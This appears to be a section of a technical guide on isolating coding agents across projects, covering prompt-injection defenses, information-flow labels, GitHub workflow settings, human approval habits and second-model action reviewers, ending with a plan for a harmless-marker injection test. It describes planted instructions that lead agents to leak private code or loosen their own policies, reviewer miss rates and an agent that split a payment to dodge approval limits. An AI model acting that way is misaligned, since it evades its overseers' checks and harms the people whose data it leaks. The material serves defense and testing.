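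Step four applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies this test to successive policies, and CapScope uses essentially the same test for delegation between an agent and its sub-agents.

Suppose the agent starts with permission to edit any source file in parser and then finds the bug in one file. Progent can automatically narrow the permission to that file. If a planted instruction leads the model to add permission to post a public comment, the solver detects the expansion and Progent requests approval.

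Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as banking and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. Most of these tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In the main experiments, Shi, He and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the results don't show how much the solver contributes. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and careful human approval reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

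*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a planted instruction could lead the model to loosen its own policy. The solver addresses this risk when someone reviews policy expansions, but not when the harness approves them automatically.

Progent did worse in tests by researchers who had built a competing system. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three newer models and reported results for the most successful type of attack on each. On MCPTox, which plants instructions in tool descriptions, Progent reduced attack success from 33–87% to 9–46%. On another benchmark, PASB, 63–80% of attacks still succeeded. Progent's policy writer trusts tool descriptions, which may explain part of the MCPTox result. A developer who uses MCP servers should therefore review the tool descriptions or write the policy by hand.

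Progent can also give each sub-agent its own policy, but its test with several agents used one policy for all of them. That shared policy has the same weakness as the task-wide policy in the CapScope trial.

### PACT: checking where an argument came from

CapScope's capabilities and Progent's rules don't directly check why an agent chose a particular argument. If an agent may comment on any parser issue, both systems allow a comment on the wrong one. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which checks where each argument came from.

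PACT gives every argument a role. For example, a recipient or file path is a target, while the text of a message is content. It also records where each value came from, using four levels of trust: trusted constants, the user's request, tool output and outside sources. A value built from several sources gets the lowest level among them. PACT blocks a call if any argument falls below the minimum level for its role.

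When the agent posts a public comment on parser, the repository and issue number must come from the developer's request, but the stranger's report may influence the text. A planted instruction could then change what the comment says but not where the agent posts it. A single rule for the whole call would have to either let the stranger influence the destination as well as the text or block the comment.

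When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct origins, PACT blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action in 17 test scenarios. In a more realistic test on AgentDojo, where PACT inferred the roles and origins automatically, it blocked every attack on the three strongest models. However, agents completed 38.1–46.4% of their legitimate tasks with PACT, compared with 46.4–59.8% without a defense.

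The security gain in that test was small in absolute terms. Without a defense, the three models already resisted 24 to 26 of AgentDojo's 27 attacks, so PACT stopped one to three more per model.

PACT also often assigned the wrong labels. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct origin 77.4% of the time. A wrong role can block normal work, and a wrong origin can let an attacker choose a target.

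The main results for Progent and PACT don't come from coding tasks, so they can't be compared directly with CapScope's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate least privilege, and suggests measuring wrongly blocked actions and user burden as well as attacks.

PACT is most useful for tools with clearly separated arguments, such as one that posts a comment. Shell commands are harder because they combine program, files and options in one string, and an agent fixing a reported bug will often base that string on the report. Code edits are also difficult because the new code is content, so PACT allows a stranger's text to influence it, and a harmful patch can pass.

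For the bug fix, CapScope's separate permissions are the best starting point because they limit shell commands and file edits, which make up most of the work. A PACT-style check could then cover the few tools that publish. To keep billing's code out of a permitted comment, the harness would also need to track which text came from billing.

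## Tasks that need several projects at once

The developer's request needs changes in both parser and billing, so a rule of one project per session forbids it. Narrow permissions such as CapScope's don't stop an agent from copying text between projects it is allowed to use, so the developer also has to control how information moves between parser and billing.

There are three ways to handle a task that needs several projects at once. The developer can run a parser session and a billing session, with the first passing only a short result in a fixed format to the second. A single session can do all the work while the harness tracks where each piece of data came from. Or the agent can commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text can't change which steps follow.

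### Two rules for reading and writing

All three methods use ideas from information flow control, which allows or blocks data movement based on where the data came from and where it is going. In the decentralized version, each project can have its own tags, so billing's secrets and deploy's secrets stay distinct.

Every piece of data, every destination and every agent has two sets of tags. The secrecy label *S* lists the confidential sources involved. The integrity label *I* lists the kinds of vetting that the data has passed or that a destination requires. For an agent, *I* is the minimum vetting it demands of anything it reads. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, gives these rules:

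| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source | *S*(source) ⊆ *S*(agent) | *I*(source) ⊇ *I*(agent) |
| Write to a destination | *S*(destination) ⊇ *S*(agent) | *I*(destination) ⊆ *I*(agent) |

An agent may therefore read only secrets it has clearance for, and only data that meets its minimum level of vetting. It may write only to places that already hold every secret it might have read, and that require no more vetting than its sources have had.

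In the example, the stranger's issue and a public comment on parser both have empty labels, *S* = ∅ and *I* = ∅. Billing's code has *S* = {billing} and *I* = {reviewed}. Suppose an instruction planted in the issue tells the agent to read billing's code and post it as a comment. The outcome depends on the agent's own labels:

| Agent's labels | Read the issue | Read billing's code | Comment on parser |
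|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = ∅, *I* = ∅ | Allowed | Refused: {billing} ⊄ ∅ | Allowed |
| *S* = {billing}, *I* = ∅ | Allowed | Allowed | Refused: the comment's ∅ does not contain {billing} |
| *S* = {billing}, *I* = {reviewed} | Refused: the issue's ∅ does not contain {reviewed} | Allowed | Refused for the same reason as in the row above |

No choice of labels permits all three steps, because the agent needs the billing tag in its secrecy label to read billing but needs that label to be empty to comment in public. The leak therefore fails even if the model tries to follow the planted instruction.

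The integrity rule protects billing from unwanted changes. An agent that has read the issue has *I* = ∅, so it can't write directly to code that requires {reviewed}. It can still open a draft pull request in billing. The draft has *S* = {billing} and *I* = ∅, and a reviewer can decide whether to merge it. Deploy's settings also require {reviewed}, so the agent couldn't change them even if it had the right token.

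When an agent combines data from two sources, the result gets every secrecy label from either source but only the integrity labels that both share. A summary of billing's code and the issue is therefore as secret as billing and as untrusted as the issue.

### Two sessions and a restricted result

The two-session method splits the request at the point where the labels conflict:

1. A session with access only to parser reads the issue and proposes a fix.
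2. A maintainer reviews the fix and merges it.
3. The harness passes a short record of the change to a new session.
4. The new session reads billing and parser's merged code, and proposes the update to billing.

The work is split between two sessions so that neither can both read the stranger's issue and access billing. Information moves from the public project to the private one, so the transfer doesn't expose private data, but the record could contain a planted instruction.

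A fixed format prevents this. Suppose parser has 40 public functions, and the harness lists them from the default branch before the first session starts:

| Field | Permitted values | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Changed function | One of the 40 names | 5.3 bits |
| Kind of change | Arguments, return value, behavior or none | 2 bits |
| Parser's tests pass | Yes or no | 1 bit |

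The harness rejects any other record. An attacker with complete control of the first session could therefore choose only among 40 × 4 × 2 = 320 records, none of which can contain a new instruction. A false record could still waste the second session's time. Adding a free-text field for notes would remove the protection, because an attacker could write an instruction in a few sentences.

Comments in the merged fix can still carry planted text into the billing session, so the maintainer should read them as carefully as the code.

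The billing session sometimes has to send something back, for instance when its tests fail with the new version of parser. An error log might quote billing's code, so the harness should return only "pass" or "fail". Even these answers can leak private information if there are many of them, because parser's code runs inside billing's tests, and harmful code there could make them pass or fail according to something private. Eighty answers would carry 80 bits, enough for ten characters of text, so the harness should limit the number of rounds.

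*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more automatic version. A sub-agent returns its result in a sealed, labeled container, and the main model can't read the contents without taking on their label. The sub-agent may use tools, but once it has read untrusted data, its own label restricts how it can use them.

GitHub's Aspire team, which builds tools for distributed applications, uses a similar order of work across repositories. According to GitHub, an agent turns merged product changes into documentation pull requests, which subject experts then review.

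The main drawback of using two sessions is the wait for a review between them. Two sessions also suit some tasks poorly, such as those Chen and colleagues chose, whose tests pass only when every repository has its patch. Neither session could confirm the result alone. A script, rather than an agent, can run the combined tests in the temporary virtual machine and report only whether they passed.

### One session that tracks labels

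FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets one agent work with data of different kinds. Reading a piece of data normally adds its restrictions to everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES delays this by hiding the data from the model that plans the work:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on each field.
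2. If a field is more restricted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call.
4. If the planning model needs to know something about the contents, it can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools.
5. The planning model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

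Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows consequential actions only when untrusted data has not influenced the choice of action. Another allows data to be sent only to destinations whose readers are all permitted to read it.

The isolated model's answer can have a fixed type, such as yes-or-no or one item from a list. FIDES includes the type in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text while rejecting a free-text answer from the same source. The restricted record between two sessions uses the same idea.

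Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 planted instructions, and FIDES with its checks carried out none. The checks also stopped every attack against an ordinary agent, but at a greater cost to its legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Set of tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
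|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Mean of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES therefore recovered some of the work that the checks had blocked, but completed far less than an unprotected agent. Much of the loss came from hiding data in variables. With the checks turned off, FIDES still completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3% for the same mechanisms, but doesn't name the model.

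With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less performance.

Shell commands make this harder to apply to coding. A single test run can read every file in its sandbox, and the harness can't track which files influenced which line of output, so it has to give the whole output the combined labels of everything the command could read. If the sandbox contains parser, billing and text from the issue, every test log is labeled private and untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies choosing what to label separately as an open challenge, since a model processes its context as one stream.

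FIDES also doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choices. If an agent calls a public tool only when a setting in billing is on, the call reveals that the setting is on, even though it contains no private text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost any public action after a private read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes a stricter model that includes such choices, and argues that these leaks can be efficient where data also determines what a program does.

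### A plan made before reading

Willison's Dual LLM pattern, from 2023, splits an agent into a planning model that can use tools but never sees untrusted data, and a second model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. FIDES and CaMeL, another system from 2025, both implement this pattern, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). CaMeL keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context, so that data can't redirect the plan.

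In its strictest form, the agent fixes every step in advance. Whether this can work depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data turns out to be. If *T*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task for data *d*, the task is data independent when

⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅

"Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data independent because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. "Create an event if any of them asks for a meeting" is not, because whether to create an event depends on their contents. In AgentDojo, 95% of workspace tasks and 90% of travel tasks are data independent, compared with about 57% of Slack tasks and 56% of banking tasks. Many of these tasks need an isolated model to summarize or extract text.

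Costa and colleagues also tested an agent that could pass variables between tools but could not read their contents or query an isolated model. It completed a mean of 45.9% of tasks with the checks on, and no attack succeeded even with the checks off. This shows how much a strict fixed plan can limit the tasks an agent completes, at least with GPT-4o.

Fixing the reported bug is not data independent. The agent has to read the issue to find the faulty function, and read the code to decide what to change. Updating billing afterwards can be, if the plan is coarse enough:

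1. Download the merged version of parser.
2. Change the version number in billing.
3. Run billing's tests.
4. Open a draft pull request with the result.

A script could do most of this without a model. But if the tests fail, an agent has to read the errors and choose edits that the plan could not specify.

A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee that the contents are right. An instruction planted in an email can't add a recipient to the plan, but it might lead the isolated model to write an empty summary. If the plan includes reading billing and commenting on parser, following it exactly would leak private code, so the comment still needs a label check.

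### Choosing a method for the bug fix

| | Two sessions | One session with labels | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent adapt to what it reads? | Yes, within each project | Yes, but its options shrink | No |
| What keeps billing's code out of a public comment? | The session that works on parser can't read billing | The harness refuses the write | The plan contains no such step |
| What does it need? | A format check and a review | Labels on every tool result | A task with predictable steps |
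| Main drawback | Waiting between sessions | Blocked work and new software | Few coding tasks qualify |

Two sessions are the best choice for the developer's request. They need no new software, and they work with the shell commands that coding agents use most. They are also safer than a single session on the temporary virtual machine, which relies on the network limit to prevent a leak. A single session there is still useful when an agent must repeatedly change both projects to find a solution.

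### The objection that labels spread

Labels only become more restrictive as an agent reads. Once a session has read both the issue and billing, everything it writes is labeled private and untrusted. The agent then can't update parser's changelog or answer the person who reported the bug, even if its text reveals nothing private. In a long session, the labels could become so restrictive that the agent has nowhere useful left to write, a problem researchers call label creep.

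Experiments support the objection. In Costa and colleagues' tests, label-based checks reduced an ordinary agent's results on the Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems with different numbers and kinds of agents, connected in different ways. Some designs reduced the loss of useful work, but none could fully prevent it.

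Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need controlled release. One kind, declassification, allows a specified release of secret data. The other, endorsement, allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. In the two-session method, the maintainer's review endorses the parser fix, and returning only "pass" or "fail" declassifies one bit about billing.

The difficulty is deciding who or what may approve a release. A fixed format is the most predictable, since its designer can count what it lets through. A language model can judge free text, but the text may mislead it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) limits this risk by having ordinary code compare the labels of the data and the recipient. A model checks the content only when the recipient is unknown.

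Whatever makes the decision, an agent that has read the stranger's issue should not be able to trigger a release of billing's data, because the issue could contain a planted instruction to release it. Costa and colleagues describe a policy like this, which allows data to be released against the normal rules only if the decision was made in a trusted context.

Label creep is a strong argument against long sessions that mix projects. It matters less for short sessions, because each new session starts without the previous one's context and labels.

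### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies part of this theory. Its integrity filter sits between the agent and GitHub, labels each item that a tool returns, and removes items below a minimum level before the model sees them. GitHub defines these levels:

| Level | What has it |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits in the default branch |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests in public repositories that don't come from a fork; everything in private repositories |
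| unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| none | Content from users with no history in the project |
| blocked | Content from users on a block list, which no agent sees |

If an owner sets the minimum to "approved", the agent can't see a stranger's bug report. Maintainers can raise an item to "approved" by adding its author to a list of trusted users or by applying a chosen label. They can also lower an item to "none" with a refusal label, which overrides both the trusted list and the chosen label, but nothing overrides the block list.

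Reactions have similar effects if the owner turns that feature on. With its default settings, a maintainer's thumbs-up or heart raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". A label such as "agent-approved" is clearer, because a maintainer who gives a thumbs-up to thank someone could approve text they haven't checked.

The maintainer should check the issue's raw text for hidden comments before adding the label. GitHub's documentation does not mention the approval lapsing if the author later edits the issue. For an important task, the maintainer would be safer opening a new issue that describes the bug in their own words.

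The levels depend partly on where text is, so they don't always reflect where it came from. Everything in a private repository counts as at least "approved", so if someone copies a file from a stranger's pull request into billing, a planted instruction in the file rises from "none" to "approved". Merging has a similar effect, since a merged pull request gets the highest level no matter who wrote it. Reviewers usually concentrate on the code, so they may pay less attention to the pull request's description.

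Public repositories automatically get a minimum level of "approved", but private ones get no minimum. A workflow in billing that also reads parser should therefore set the minimum level itself. Setup steps that run before the agent also need care, because their filter applies the minimum level but ignores the user lists and labels.

The filter does not prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub Next stated in June 2026 that the system tracked secrecy but did not enforce it. The design of the output check helps explain this. According to GitHub's documentation from that month, the secrecy tags an output tool accepts come from the list of repositories the agent may read. If the list is "all" or "public", the tool accepts everything. *gh aw mcpg*, GitHub's gateway documentation, gives the same mapping. An agent permitted to read the billing repository could therefore publish that repository's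 code in a comment, the route Levi demonstrated in GitLost.

GitHub seems to have changed this since with *feat* (2026), a pull request merged on July 12. It adds a setting, `private-to-public-flows`, that turns off protections against private data reaching public places. The names in the code suggest that one protection limits reading to public repositories and another checks whether a destination is public. An owner can exempt particular tools from the destination check. Turning off both protections for everything causes an error in strict mode.

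The setting turns protections off, which implies that they are on without it. However, the evidence is an unofficial copy of the pull request, and it doesn't show how well the protections work. The developer should leave the setting out, use strict mode, and still keep billing out of any workflow that publishes.

### Reading and writing lists

GitHub Agentic Workflows has separate repository lists for reading and writing, both named `allowed-repos`. Under `tools.github`, the list restricts which repositories GitHub's tools can read. Under a safe output, it instead adds repositories that the agent may choose as destinations.

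The reading list defaults to "all" if the owner leaves it out. Other values are "public", "current" for the workflow's own repository, and a list of names or patterns. A pattern such as `acme/*` also covers repositories that the company creates later, so exact names are safer.

If the write settings are missing, the agent can propose changes only in the workflow's own repository. According to GitHub, `target-repo` selects a different repository, which is permitted even if it isn't on the `allowed-repos` list. An owner who wants to remove a destination therefore has to check both settings.

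The developer can implement the two-session method with two workflows. This one belongs in parser:

```yaml
on: workflow_dispatch
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [repos, issues]
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: approved
    approval-labels: ["agent-approved"]
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    title-prefix: "[bug fix] "
```

A maintainer starts it by hand after labeling the issue. The agent can read only parser, and can only propose a pull request there. After a maintainer merges the fix, someone starts this workflow in billing:

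```yaml
on: workflow_dispatch
permissions:
  contents: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [repos]
    allowed-repos: ["acme/billing", "acme/parser"]
    min-integrity: merged
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    title-prefix: "[parser update] "
```

The second agent reads merged code from both projects. Its tools don't give it access to issues or pull requests, so it can't fetch the bug report or an outsider's description of a change. It has no `target-repo` setting, so it can open its proposal only in billing.

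Neither workflow needs an extra token for reading, because each reads only its own repository and, in billing's case, the public parser. For workflows that do need a token, GitHub's *MultiRepoOps* recommends using a GitHub App that can access only the target repositories, and testing on public repositories first.

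## Approving exceptions

Some tasks turn out to need an action that the defaults block. Suppose the developer starts a session in parser to fix the bug, and the harness blocks reads in other projects. Partway through, the agent needs to know whether billing passes dates to the faulty function as text or as numbers, because one possible fix would break callers that use text. The answer is in `~/work/billing/rates.py`, a private file.

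### Who can grant an exception

| Who or what decides | When | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, at a prompt | During the task | Knows what the task is for | May approve without reading |
| A stored rule | Before the task | Gives the same answer every time | Ignores what the agent has read since |
| An administrator | Before the task, for the whole company | Developers and repositories can't override the decision | Slow, and may not know the task |
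| A second model | During the task | Can review hundreds of actions without interrupting anyone | Can misjudge what the user authorized |

Administrators can also limit what everyone else may approve. In Claude Code, the managed setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes the company's settings the only source of permission rules. OpenAI allows its developers to use only two Codex modes, both with a sandbox.

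Having a second model review permission requests changes only who answers them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's main agent keeps the same file and network limits when a reviewing agent takes over answering requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticizes commercial agents for often making users choose between many prompts and a model reviewer they may barely control.

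### How people answer prompts

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, which is not significantly different.

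Developers counted toward the 61% if they often approved even one of seven types of action without close review, so the figure doesn't mean that they approve everything carelessly. Across the whole sample, 21% often approved reading secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and come from an unrepresentative sample, but they suggest that security training alone won't fix approval habits.

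*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Only 32% said they check which file a request names, and 98% were more willing to approve read-only access than other kinds. Most people would therefore see a request to read billing from a parser session as harmless, although a leak requires no other access to billing.

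Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the command in one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

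In normal use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of those prompts probably concern safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so it may work better to ask about access to a second project once, as part of the plan, than to ask file by file.

An "ask" rule leaves the decision to an approval prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Some of them first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". This group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action individually. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under standing rules. If the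 developer already knows that a parser session should never read deploy, a deny rule is better than a prompt.

### What fewer prompts achieve

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so giving them fewer prompts to review wouldn't make them reliable.

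*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval fatigue and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire. A separate scenario shows why the choice of prompts matters. An agent split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval, and this worked every time until the researchers limited the total.

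Claude Code's default sandbox has a similar gap because it lets commands read most of the disk. If the developer turns on automatic approval for sandboxed commands, a parser session may be able to read billing's files without a prompt.

### How long an approval lasts and where it applies

| Reach | Example in Claude Code | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Once | "Yes" to a shell command | Reading one file in another project |
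| This session | "Yes" to a new host | Downloading a package from an unfamiliar site |
| This project | "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command | Running parser's tests |
| All projects | An allow rule in the developer's user settings | A harmless command that every project needs |

An approval can cover more than the developer expects. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for `npm test` whose "don't ask again" option covers `npm test *`, or any command that begins with those words. Claude Code saves that rule for the whole repository, including all its worktrees. A rule that a maintainer saves while fixing a bug therefore also applies to an agent sorting strangers' issues in another worktree. This is another reason to give that agent its own clone.

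Network approvals can apply even more widely. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an administrator requires the sandbox, choosing "don't ask again" for a host saves the approval to the developer's user settings, so it applies in every project. This is probably because a required sandbox ignores project settings that loosen it, so a rule saved in the parser project might have no effect. A stricter company policy therefore makes the developer's approval apply more widely. Administrators can prevent this with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which blocks hosts that aren't on the company's list instead of asking the developer. In auto mode, Claude Code can also allow a host for a single command without saving the approval.

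People often choose a lasting approval just to make prompts stop. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" for this reason. ConLeash, the system tested there, tied each of these approvals to a specific boundary, while the ordinary version approved the whole tool. Narrowing the broadest option limits the damage from a careless approval.

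*From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when an agent asks for a reusable permission, text in the repository can influence how broad that permission is. The developer should therefore approve single actions during a task and write lasting rules separately, in the settings.

### What a prompt must show

Every approval prompt should show the project, the target and the duration.

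The approval prompt should give the full names of both the session's project and the project the agent is asking to reach. A path such as `../billing/rates.py` is easy to misread when the developer is thinking about the parser project.

Many approval prompts show a command but not what it will affect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The harness often can't predict what a script will open. In that case, the prompt should list the folders and hosts the sandbox would let the script reach.

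The developer should see when an approval ends and where else it applies. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow. This is a good practice, but the `npm test` prompt in its documentation doesn't show which repository the saved rule would apply to.

The harness should write these lines itself, because planted text may have influenced the agent's description of the request. The harness can still show the agent's reason, marked as unverified.

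A refusal also needs a defined scope. If the developer refuses one command that prints `rates.py`, the agent may try another command that opens the same file. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out an approach. If a file is private, a refusal should block all access to it for the whole session.

### Review by a second model

The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This keeps planted text and persuasive arguments away from the classifier. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

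In that design, the classifier doesn't check reads by the built-in file tools or edits inside the project, so it doesn't replace a block on reading other projects.

Anthropic measured the following error rates for that version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
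| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the branch's history.

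In the experiment with paid testers, a later version of the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Its performance didn't decline in long sessions. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

The experiment compares the classifier with people clicking through prompts, not with a careful reviewer. Anthropic, which sells the product, concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

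OpenAI reports similar figures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer handled the other 720. It rejected seven, and only three of those rejections led the agent to stop and ask the user. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's intent and 99.3% of planted-instruction attacks aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company says the reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

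An independent test was much less favorable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents maintenance tasks whose requests left some limits unstated. One request asked the agent to delete old files without saying that only the user's own files were meant. The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and had each product's checker judge the same actions again:

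| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

These rates are higher than the vendors' because the actions were mostly ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output included the rule that prohibited the action, so the checker couldn't have known about it. A stronger checking model didn't solve this. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

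The test used a benchmark designed to be ambiguous, and its scope statements came from the answer key, so real instructions would probably help less. It also didn't measure resistance to attackers. But stating the scope takes only a sentence or two. For the bug fix, the developer could write: "Work only in parser. Don't read or change billing or deploy."

Stating the scope doesn't make a checker reliable enough to enforce it. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

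Automatic review also removes a pause that can be useful. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer reports that cross-repository work no longer stalls on approvals for folder access. But when a session working in parser asks to read billing, the pause gives the developer a chance to notice that the session has already read text written by a stranger. A second model can review routine requests within parser, but a person should decide whether the session may read billing.

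### A request to read billing

A one-time approval to read a file has a lasting effect because the contents stay in the agent's context. If the developer allows the read, the harness should therefore block pushes, comments and network access for the rest of the session. The developer can review the fix and publish it afterwards.

Often the developer doesn't need to allow the read. The agent only needs to know how billing passes dates, and the developer can tell it. Claude Code lets users attach a comment to a refusal, and the agent receives that comment as the reason and can use it to continue.

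The sample prompt below offers both choices and no lasting approval:

```text
READ A FILE IN ANOTHER PROJECT

For example, an agent working in the public project `acme/parser` has read an issue by an outside user and now requests access to `~/work/billing/rates.py` in the private project `acme/billing`. The request covers a single read of that file only, and the contents stay in the session until it ends. If the user allows it, the agent can't push, comment or access the network for the rest of the session.

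Agent's reason (not checked):
                    Find out how billing passes dates to parser.

[1] Deny, and block billing for this session
[2] Deny, and answer the agent's question myself
[3] Allow this read once
```

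## Testing the separation and responding when it fails

The separation between the parser, billing and deploy projects depends on sandbox paths, token scopes, permission rules and people's answers to prompts. A mistake in any of these, or an update to the agent, can open a route between projects. A team can test for this by planting a harmless instruction in one project and checking whether it has any effect in another.

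### A test with a harmless marker

The marker is text in one project that asks the agent to create an empty file with a random name in another. No ordinary task would create that file, so if it appears, text in the first project has caused an action in the second.

The team should run the test on copies of its projects that contain invented data, on a machine with no real credentials. The agent's version, settings, sandbox and token types should match those in daily use. Suitable places for the text are the README, AGENTS.md, a source comment, the test output and an issue. Bouras and colleagues also used the first four, and an issue is included because strangers can write there. Three projects give six directed pairs, so testing all five places with three repeats takes 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 runs.

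Each run has four steps:

1. A script restores the copies and puts the marker request in one place in the first project.
2. The agent gets an ordinary task in that project, such as a small bug fix, that requires reading the chosen place.
3. The script searches the second project for the marker.
4. The script starts a new session on an ordinary task in the second project, then searches again.

The last step catches text that passes through shared notes or settings. If the sandbox works, a parser session can't write to deploy directly, so a team is more likely to have missed this slower route.

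Reading a file leaves no trace in the project, so the team has to use a different marker to detect leaks. They can put a random string in each project and use the planted text to instruct the agent to copy another project's string. The script then searches everything the session wrote or sent for that string. Testing for leaks as well doubles the number of runs to 180.

For every run, the script should record three results separately:

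| Result | Where the script finds it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent try to carry out the request? | The harness's log of tool calls |
| Did the boundary refuse? | The refusals in the log, and the absence of the marker |
| Did the agent finish its real task? | The project's own tests |

If the script recorded only whether the marker appeared, a weak boundary could look strong because the model ignored the text. If the agent tries to cross the boundary in 12 of the 90 runs and the boundary blocks every attempt, only those 12 runs test the boundary, and the other 78 are evidence only about the model.

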